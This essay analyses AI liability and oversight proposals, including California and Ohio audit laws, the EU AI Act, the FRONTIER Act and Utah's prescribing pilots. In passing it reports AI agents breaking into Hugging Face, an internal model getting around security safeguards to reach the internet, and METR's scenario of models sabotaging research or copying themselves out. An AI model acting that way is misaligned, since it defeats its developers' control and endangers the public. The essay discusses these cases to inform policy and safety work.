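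The bill stalled in 2025, and the version of January 5, 2026 contained neither the defense nor the presumption. Freedman had told Axios that the type of legal protection would change, but the committee analyses do not explain why both were removed. Opposition from consumer lawyers and advocacy groups is a likely reason, though this is an inference. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses still repeated an estimate of what the presumption would cost the courts after the presumption was removed. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it offered immunity, now objected that it "lacks clear incentives".

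Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had included that wording in its July amendments, and the wording is close to what the consumer lawyers had asked for more than a year earlier.

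The law kept several of the supporters' other ideas. A state agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks, and must review its criteria regularly. Where practicable, it must accept existing audits that meet its requirements, which addresses the modest complaint about paying twice. Nobody has to hire an IVO. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria, so it will take time for the system to move as fast as supporters described.

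OpenAI supported the final bill and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, opposed the bill because it would add California-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing.

### Ohio's stronger presumption

Ohio's House Bill 628, which Representative Mathews introduced in December 2025, keeps the legal reward. Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, explains the scheme for the state legislature. The attorney general licenses IVOs to verify AI products against particular risks, and can limit a license to one part of the market. Verification is voluntary. If a verified product injures someone, the court presumes that the defendant is not liable, provided that:

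- a licensed IVO had verified the product at the time of the injury
- the injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and had verified
- the product belonged to the part of the market, if any, that the license named

These conditions make the relief narrower than California's original shield. A cybersecurity certificate would not help a company whose chatbot recommended the wrong dose.

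The presumption is much harder to overcome than California's, though. The injured person needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which is that something is more likely true than not. That evidence must show that the defendant did at least one of six things, and that this was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible:

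- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
- obtained verification through important false statements or omissions
- broke a promise to the IVO
- failed to meet a condition of the verification
- failed to disclose a newly found risk or other required information
- failed to make a correction that the IVO had ordered

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list of exceptions, so someone who proves only that a company was careless still loses. The bill's term for this is a "rebuttable presumption", but in practice it is closer to a full defense with exceptions.

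The exceptions do give companies a good reason to be honest with their certifiers. A developer that finds a new danger and hides it risks losing its protection, so the IVO should hear about problems that might otherwise come out only in a lawsuit. California's original shield had no comparable exception for concealment short of intentional misconduct.

Passing a test before release would also not be enough to keep the protection. An IVO must withdraw verification, even after release, if the company stops cooperating with monitoring, breaks its own AI policies, or fails to meet the IVO's requirements or make the corrections it orders. The bill relies on a private body for continuing oversight and reduces the role of the courts.

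The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* requires an IVO's license to be revoked if its plan is misleading, if it fails to follow that plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence from the AI industry, if new technology makes its methods obsolete, or if a product it verified causes a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent. The attorney general may first offer the IVO a chance to fix the problem if the public interest requires it. The person whose injury exposed the problem would still face the presumption, because the product was verified when the injury happened.

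Ohio's bill also puts the argument about speed into practice. An IVO can change its tests as soon as it notifies the attorney general, who then has six months to object. If the attorney general rejects the change, the IVO has 30 days to revise its plan and decide which products need another assessment. This could let tests keep up with the technology, but companies might be legally protected for several months by tests that the state later found inadequate.

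### One lawsuit under three regimes

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that renews prescriptions and holds a valid certificate covering dangerous drug combinations. An update breaks part of the software that checks for those combinations. Over the next six weeks, three pharmacists report bad renewals. Staff log the complaints but leave the repair for the next scheduled release. The chatbot then renews warfarin, a blood thinner, for a patient who has just started an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. The patient has a serious bleed and faces $400,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

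With no relief, the patient must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the bleed. The complaint log is strong evidence for the patient. The company can show the jury its certificate, but the jury may well decide that a careful company would have acted sooner. The law signed in California provides no relief, so the patient's case would be decided this way there.

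Under California's 2025 presumption, the court first assumes that the company took reasonable care. The patient then produces the log, the judge finds that it contradicts this assumption, and the case continues much as before.

Under Ohio's presumption, the log may not be enough for the patient to win. If the company hid the complaints from its IVO, the patient can win by proving clearly that the concealment led to the injury. If the company passed the complaints on promptly and the IVO had not yet ordered a repair, the patient probably loses, unless the delay counted as reckless or broke some other condition.

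Under the full defense in California's March 2025 text, the company proves that the chatbot had a certificate on the day of the bleed. The company was careless to leave the repair for six weeks, but it did not mean to hurt anyone, so the case ends and the patient or the patient's insurer bears the $400,000.

| What the patient can prove | No relief | California's 2025 presumption | Ohio's presumption | Full defense |
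|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the chatbot's renewal caused the bleed | Probably loses | Probably loses | Loses | Loses |
| A careless delay that the company reported to its certifier | Probably wins | Probably wins | Probably loses | Loses |
| A careless delay that the company hid from its certifier | Probably wins | Probably wins | Can win with clear and convincing evidence | Depends on whether hiding it counts as intentional misconduct |

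The rules matter even if the case never reaches a jury, because they affect how much the company will offer to settle. If both sides think the patient has a 60% chance of winning $400,000, the claim is worth about $240,000 before legal costs. If Ohio's standard cut that chance to 15%, the claim would be worth about $60,000, and the patient might struggle to find a lawyer willing to take it.

### Immunity for disclosure

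The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would give AI developers immunity from civil liability without requiring their products to pass a test. The immunity would apply when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client and the product makes an error.

To qualify, the developer must publish two documents before release and keep them up to date. A model card describes the training data, the testing methods and results, and the product's limitations. A model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. The developer must also give professionals clear information about known failures and appropriate uses. The bill sets no minimum score, so a developer could qualify with mediocre results.

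The reasoning is that a professional who knows a tool's weaknesses can decide when to trust it. That works fairly well for choosing a tool but less well for catching an individual mistake. A doctor can learn from a model card that a chatbot misses one dangerous combination in 500, but not which patient has the one it missed.

The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and it does not block fraud claims. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new type of failure. If it misses that deadline, it loses the immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

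In the warfarin case, the company would get no protection under this bill, because no professional was using the chatbot when it renewed the prescription. If a doctor had used the same software to approve the renewal, the developer could be immune, which would leave the doctor as the obvious person to sue.

### Sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes, such as Utah's program for Doctronic, give a company relief when it enters a supervised trial, before anyone knows how well the product works.

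Article 57 of the EU AI Act provides for national sandboxes in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a plan agreed with the authorities. If the company follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaking the Act. The company remains liable for damage to other people, and the authorities can suspend the trial if they find a serious risk that the company can't adequately reduce.

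When a company completes the trial, the authority also gives it written proof of the work done and a report on the results. Regulators and the bodies that assess high-risk products must take these documents into account favorably, to speed up approval. But a successful trial does not remove the company's duties once the product is on the market.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in 2025, would go further. Companies could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive federal regulations that stood in the way of an AI product. An applicant would have to explain the risks and how it would reduce them, and report harmful incidents during the waiver. Regulations outside the waiver would still apply, as would state law. Each waiver would last two years, but a company could renew it for up to ten years in total. After several renewals, a product could have millions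 of ordinary customers while its maker still operated under rules meant for a trial.

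## The view that test results should set the strength of later controls

This approach, usually called risk-proportionate control, treats a test result as strong or weak evidence about risk and adjusts later controls to match. Under a certification scheme like Ohio's, by contrast, much depends on whether a product is verified on the day it injures someone. A good result may justify lighter controls on a system, but not removing them, because the evidence may be wrong or out of date. A poor result calls for stricter controls, and so does an unclear one, which is why Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections when its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons.

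### Loosening controls as evidence builds up

The best argument for this approach is that people learn things from real use that no test before release could reveal, and they can relax the controls as they learn.

Suppose a physician can review each prescription that a chatbot writes. A review costs $20 and catches 80% of harmful errors, and a harmful error costs the patient $2,000 on average. Reviewing every prescription is worth the money if more than 1.25% contain a harmful error, because at that rate a review prevents $20 of harm on average (1.25% × 80% × $2,000). Tests with simulated patients suggest an error rate of 3%, at which each review would prevent $48 of harm on average. After several thousand real prescriptions, the reviewers find that the rate is 0.5%. At that rate, each review prevents only $8 of harm on average, so the company has a good case for no longer reviewing everything.

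Stopping reviews altogether would still be a mistake. The 0.5% figure came from the reviews, and without them an update or a new group of patients could push the rate back up to 3% unnoticed. At 400 prescriptions a week, that would add $20,000 of harm weekly, while checking one prescription in 20 would cost only $400. The checks would directly prevent less harm than they cost, but the company could use them to tell when to bring back full review.

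Adjustable controls can also allow a system to be used earlier. A regulator who could only approve or refuse the chatbot might refuse it at an estimated rate of 3%, and then nobody would collect the data that showed the true rate was lower.

In a staged release, a developer gives access to more users or allows more uses over time, with checks between the steps. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities, and Google is taking a similar approach with its medical chatbot AMIE.

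Evidence from one stage does not automatically apply to the next, though. AMIE's results in Boston, for example, came from patients who had a physician close by. Small steps help because people have to assume less at each one. A company also has to be able to go back a step, which it can't do with copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

### Before and after sale in the EU

The EU AI Act requires both an assessment before sale and oversight afterwards for the systems it classes as high-risk.

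Article 43 covers the assessment of a system against the Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants, the company does the assessment itself. For products such as medical devices, the assessment is part of the procedure under that sector's own law, which often involves an outside body. A company has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

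Under Article 72, the company must then collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still meets the requirements. The effort must be proportionate to the risks. The company must write its monitoring plan before sale, as part of the technical documentation.

Article 73 requires companies to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. A company must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It normally has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in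 a way that could hide the cause.

In the warfarin case from the previous section, the monitoring duty would apply before the reporting duty. The company would have to analyze the pharmacists' three complaints as evidence about the chatbot's performance, even though nobody had yet been hurt. The patient's bleed would be a serious incident, so the company would have to report it. If the chatbot counted as a medical device, the company would mostly report under medical device law, which has similar deadlines.

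Authorities can still intervene after a system passes the assessment. Under Article 82, an authority that finds a risk in a system must require the company to deal with it, even if the system complies fully with the Act.

The EU AI Act only partly ties controls to test results, because it sets the level of control mainly by what a system is for. Hiring software is subject to the same basic requirements whether its test results are excellent or mediocre. Evidence can matter more under the rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the European Commission has designated a model as posing such a risk, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

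Nobody knows yet how well the high-risk rules work, because the main duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Older guides still give the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

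### The FRONTIER Act

The United States has no comparable federal law, but a bill from July 2026 would create a system of continuing assessment for the largest AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as a national, risk-based framework.

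The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers. The financial figures cover the previous three years, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model, and incident reports |
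| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, and regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

In the yearly audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO therefore reviews the company's whole way of managing risk, which is close to what the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked for.

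An IVO must report at least every six months, but it can report more often depending on how severe the risks are and how fast they are changing. This part of the bill most clearly ties the strength of a control to the evidence.

The IVO must also correct its findings between reports. Suppose it reports in January that a company's safeguards are adequate, then concludes on March 10 that a new jailbreak has invalidated that finding. It must send a supplemental report to the company and the Commerce Department by March 17. The company has until March 24 to explain what it will do, and the IVO has until March 31 to judge whether that is enough. If the IVO thinks the danger is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by March 13.

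These deadlines are short, but they start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, which could be well after the evidence appears. The bill fines companies for failing to respond to the IVO but sets no fine for rejecting its advice. Regulations might fill that gap, since the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

Developers in every tier must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. Such incidents include theft of a model's parameters, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. It isn't obvious how these rules would apply to the accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The break-in sounds like a loss of control, but the bill does not define the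 phrase.

In the most serious cases, the Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. The order can be narrow, such as one that leaves a model on sale but closes it to certain users, or one that requires a particular safeguard. The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which is based on a preliminary judgment and lasts no more than 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem before then. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

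#### Liability and state law

The bill gives developers no immunity in return for a good assessment, so an injured person could still sue them under ordinary state law.

The IVOs get immunity from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The victim must prove the misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the rules can't be found to have committed it. Few organizations could afford to assess these models if they might have to pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But with immunity this broad, a careless IVO mainly risks losing its license.

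The July text would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, or safety incident reports. It would probably override Illinois's audit law, though a court might have to decide what "new" means. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people use AI, and protect children.

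This override does not depend on any test result, and it benefits every AI developer, including those too small to be subject to most of the bill's own duties. A company below the first tier would face neither a federal nor a state assessment for catastrophic risk.

The override was still a retreat from the sponsors' June draft, which would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the July bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing rules but still wanted improvements to the text.

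#### Where the bill stands

The July bill is H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after its referral to committee on July 23. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

Trahan has since produced a revised version. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte had not formally joined it, although the two were still talking. Neither the revision nor its two main rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues also reported that the White House had set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, so some outside review may begin before any of these bills becomes law.

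### Who may block a model, and on what proof

A government that can adjust controls must be able to apply the strictest one, which is to stop a release. The proposals differ mainly in how much officials would have to prove before doing so.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the draft would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by late September and that Cruz said any committee vote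 would have to wait until after the November election.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), it would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. The government would have to show a court that the model posed this danger, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

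| Proposal | Who can block a model | What they must show | The courts' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk, first as a preliminary judgment and then in a written finding | A court can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful |
| Senate draft | The federal government | That the model is unsafe; the extent of the power is unsettled | The company can challenge the decision |
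| Anthropic's draft | The government, through a court | An imminent risk of harm above the thresholds | The government must persuade the court |

The burden of proof matters most when test results are unclear. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could arguably have issued a provisional order on the early evidence, and its 45 days would have covered the whole time OpenAI was unsure. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to convince a court of a danger that OpenAI had not yet confirmed.

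There are good reasons to involve a court. Blocking a safe model deprives people of its benefits, and an official might use the power to punish a company for political reasons. The July bill partly addresses this worry by making its emergency orders the only way the executive branch, including the president, can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But if the government can't act until it has proved its case, every unclear result becomes a reason to leave the model alone. Allowing a short pause on weak evidence and then requiring strong evidence fits the view in this section much better.

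The MONITOR Act would put the burden on the developer by requiring approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills.

### Utah's acne pilot

A small program in Utah shows what loosening controls in stages looks like in practice. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which goes further than Doctronic's renewals. Becker's Hospital Review described the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the physician's role shrinks in three steps:

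1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

This design is sensible for a low-risk product like acne cream, but the same schedule would be reckless for warfarin. Mistakes with acne creams are usually reversible, so it's acceptable for a physician to catch some of them after the patient has started treatment.

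But the number of patients only measures how much evidence there could be. The next step should follow the hundredth patient only if the first 100 cases went well, and somebody has to define "well" in advance.

For the first step, the most useful evidence is how often the physician changed or rejected the AI's choice, and why. A correction matters much more if the AI failed to ask about pregnancy or made a wrong diagnosis than if the physician only swapped one suitable cream for another. A physician who has approved 80 good prescriptions in a row may also stop reading them closely. The company could test for this by inserting a few deliberately wrong prescriptions, counting how many the physician caught, and withdrawing them all before they reached a patient.

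Even a perfect record over 100 patients would be fairly weak evidence. If one prescription in 100 contained a serious error, the chance of seeing none in the first 100 would be 37%. Over 500 patients, that chance falls below 1%, which is a good reason to have a physician review every case through the second step.

Moving from the second step to the third should also require evidence about what happened to the patients. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, and a popular service could reach its 500th patient long before then. The physician would know whether the prescriptions looked reasonable, but not whether they helped or how many people stopped treatment because of a painful reaction. Requiring a minimum waiting time as well as the patient count would fix this.

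The third step depends on the size of the sample. Suppose the AI treats 400 patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them at random, and an update introduces a mistake into one prescription in 50. The physician has about a 33% chance of seeing the mistake in any week. Finding it would take three weeks on average, and by then about 24 patients would have received a bad prescription. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal it sooner if someone at the company reads them.

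A scheme like this also needs rules for tightening controls, because controls based on evidence should respond to bad results as well as good ones. A serious error or a jump in the rate of corrections should bring back approval of every prescription, and a major change to the model should restart at least part of the count.

### Cost, delay and badly placed thresholds

One objection to continuing controls is that a company pays for a test once but pays for physicians, assessors and reports for as long as its product is in use. This objection is weak for the largest developers. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so even a $20 million annual assessment would add about 0.6%. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the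 bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leaves startups alone. The objection is much stronger for a small European company that makes hiring software, because the EU's high-risk rules cover it too.

Critics also worry about delay. Adjustable controls can speed up a first release, as they did in Utah, but an official who is blamed for accidents and never for lost benefits may leave a system at the strictest step indefinitely. Expiry dates help. FRONTIER's final orders, for example, are limited to 90 days, so the government must justify each renewal. The controls may also arrive late. Under the July bill, Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, companies would have a year after the first license to hire an IVO, and the IVO could take six more months to report. The first compulsory assessment might therefore come two years after the law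 passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

FRONTIER counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, so the risk from a chatbot that injured 10,000 patients one at a time would not count. Supporters can reply that the bill still lets those patients sue and lets states regulate how people use AI. That is a fair answer, but it holds only if a good result on catastrophic risk doesn't also bring relief from those other laws.

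The tiers are the hardest part to defend, because they rest on guesses about which developers are dangerous. A startup that spent $12 billion and built the most capable model in the world would not need an IVO assessment if it had earned only $1 billion. It would still need a yearly audit, but only of whether it had followed its own rules. Computing power is also an unreliable guide. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those models would not count as frontier models under the July bill.

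Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the bill stays flexible because it licenses expert assessors and avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. This does make the assessments flexible, but the July text lets the regulator only raise the thresholds for the tiers, not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, the regulator could not extend the rules to cover them, and Congress would have to pass another law.

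## The views that oversight should center on uses, or begin during development

Certification and risk-proportionate control both give a large role to the test before release. Some critics think this test comes too early, because nobody can judge how safe an AI system is without knowing who is using it and for what. Others think it comes too late, because a powerful model can do damage while still inside the company that built it.

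### Why safety depends on context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how someone will use it. They made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be ordinary, such as a reminder about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A model could refuse every request that mentions phishing and still write the reminder. To prevent that, its developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

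Narayanan and Kapoor think someone can always misuse a general-purpose model. They would rather have red teams find out what new abilities AI gives attackers than whether misuse is possible, so that other people can prepare. Most of the defenses they favor are outside the model. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious websites can stop a phishing attack whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

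Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that it would be convenient if safety were a property of models, because a company could then establish before release that its model was safe and owe damages only if that guarantee failed. The reasoning behind a certificate that protects a developer from lawsuits is similar. If they are right, such a certificate certifies something that testing the model can't measure.

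*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering assesses a machine for the particular conditions in which it will be used, such as certain road layouts and speed limits for a self-driving car. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream", because it looks for dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

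A prescription chatbot raises questions mostly about how it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor's longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), gives a similar medical example. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in validation but far worse in hospitals.

### When the model can do the whole job

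Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, and they allow several exceptions. They accept that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context, and that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on flawed medical or legal advice. Their argument is therefore a poor reason to dismiss tests of a medical chatbot. A model that doesn't know that some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect is unsafe for renewing prescriptions in any clinic.

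*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. That seems right, and it has become more important as models have improved. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that a would-be bioterrorist could already find the relevant information online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. But GPT-6 Astra has found unknown software flaws and turned them into working attacks. A criminal with a model like that has much less left to do, so testing the model alone is very informative.

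Even the Astra case partly supports the argument from context, though. A criminal and a security engineer may ask for the same attack, but the engineer wants it to fix the flaw, so it made sense for OpenAI to limit who could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The test result also gave the kind of early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor want from red teams.

### Sector rules or lawsuits alone

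People who want oversight to center on uses disagree about what form it should take. Some want stronger rules in each field. A medical regulator would decide what a chatbot may prescribe, and a labor regulator would set rules for hiring software. These regulators know the work, so they can tell a harmless mistake from a serious one. But a general-purpose model can be used in hundreds of fields, and some of its uses, such as writing propaganda, may not be any regulator's job.

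Data & Society wants more than sector rules. Its statement on the White House's testing plans called for measures throughout AI development and deployment, including audits, impact assessments that evaluate the broader effects of deployed systems, and basic data and privacy protections. It also named people who seemed to be missing from the planned working group, including labor representatives, consumer advocates, state regulators and the communities that AI affects. These people often learn of harms that laboratory tests would miss. For example, a union might hear that hiring software is rejecting older applicants long before the developer thinks to test for it.

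Narayanan and Kapoor's position is harder to classify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They regard institutions as an important source of stability, but they also criticize people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice. On this view, a new rule for a sector is welcome if it reduces harm, but not if it only protects the people who do the work now.

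Another option is to write no special rules for AI and rely on lawsuits after someone is hurt. A court has the advantage of knowing what happened, and a company whose product harms nobody pays nothing for compliance.

The argument from context makes it harder to decide whom to sue. If a phishing email leads to the theft of someone's savings, the thief may be impossible to find, and the developer can reply that its model wrote an ordinary email. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nobody yet understands well how to allocate liability for misuse. Their partial answer is to require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This is more promising than lawsuits alone, because a host can notice a pattern across hundreds of requests from one account that no single request reveals.

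### Harms that are too large or too fast to repair

One objection to waiting for evidence from use is that some harms would be too large or too sudden to repair, so a regulator that learns from incidents may act too late. Paying damages can't bring back people who die in an engineered epidemic, and few companies could cover the losses from a cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

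Kapoor and colleagues answer that society should become more resilient, which they call the most neglected part of managing AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend only on aligning models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. For a hospital, resilience might mean up-to-date software, offline backups and staff who can work on paper for a week. These precautions help no matter which model an attacker uses.

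But they also take time. A hospital can't replace all its old software in a month, and it may not know it needs to hurry unless someone has tested the new model. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, although they criticize those who treat this as the main way to keep society safe. A release test is still worth having for dangers this large, if only to give everyone else time to prepare.

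### Danger before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by the model evaluator METR, argues that testing a powerful AI model just before release can be too late, because the model could harm the public without ever leaving the company. It accepts that such testing makes sense for products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and toys, which can't cause that harm until they leave the factory.

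METR describes three ways a model could be dangerous before its release. Someone could steal the model's parameters and use them to do harm. An employee could secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model could pursue aims its developer didn't intend, and sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. A test shortly before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to stop anything an employee or the model did in the preceding months.

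METR considers training harder to reverse than either release or internal use. If a company withdraws a model, customers can no longer misuse it through the company's service. But once the parameters exist, someone can steal them even if nobody is using the model. METR compares this to research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which requires strong security long before anyone uses the results.

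In early 2025, the worry that models would misbehave inside companies was largely a prediction. The evidence is now stronger, and includes the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. A test at release would have come too late to prevent either incident.

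METR does not conclude that companies should stop testing before release. It says such tests can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers, and are probably a necessary part of developing powerful AI responsibly. But it wants more attention to other measures:

- Companies should forecast what their next models will be able to do, and test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.
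- They should secure a model's parameters before they develop something even more powerful, and monitor how staff and AI agents use it.
- They should publish their policies for managing these risks, and protect employees who report violations.

METR also thinks the public has a right to know what unreleased models can do. For instance, if people know a company has a model that can fake realistic photographs of anything, they can be more suspicious of the photographs they see.

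The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* calls for governments to define which systems are too risky to develop, and to require safety guarantees before work on a dangerous system begins. It cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as an example of how a model can escape its developer's control, which is a good argument for acting early. But it also warns that dangerous abilities may appear only after release, when people retrain a model or connect it to new tools. That is a better argument for monitoring released models than for regulating before development, when a regulator would know even less about what a model could do.

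### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved toward METR's position. In June 2026, he called for rigorous testing of frontier models, like that for cars, airplanes and drugs, and for blocking or reversing the release of any that failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would also cover training and internal use.

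The proposed law would require companies to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Government agencies, or organizations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. The testers' findings could block internal training as well as releases, and the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

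Outside evaluators would also work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks. This part best answers METR's concerns. An evaluator who gets a finished model for two weeks before release can't tell whether an employee misused it earlier or whether managers ignored a warning during training. Someone with what Amodei calls "employee-like access" might find out. Such access would go well beyond the written summaries of internal risks in the FRONTIER Act.

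Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The power to stop training would be much stronger than the court-approved block in Anthropic's earlier draft bill.

#### The waiting period

The most unusual proposal would make a company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. If each model speeds up work on its successor, people could have less and less time to test each one.

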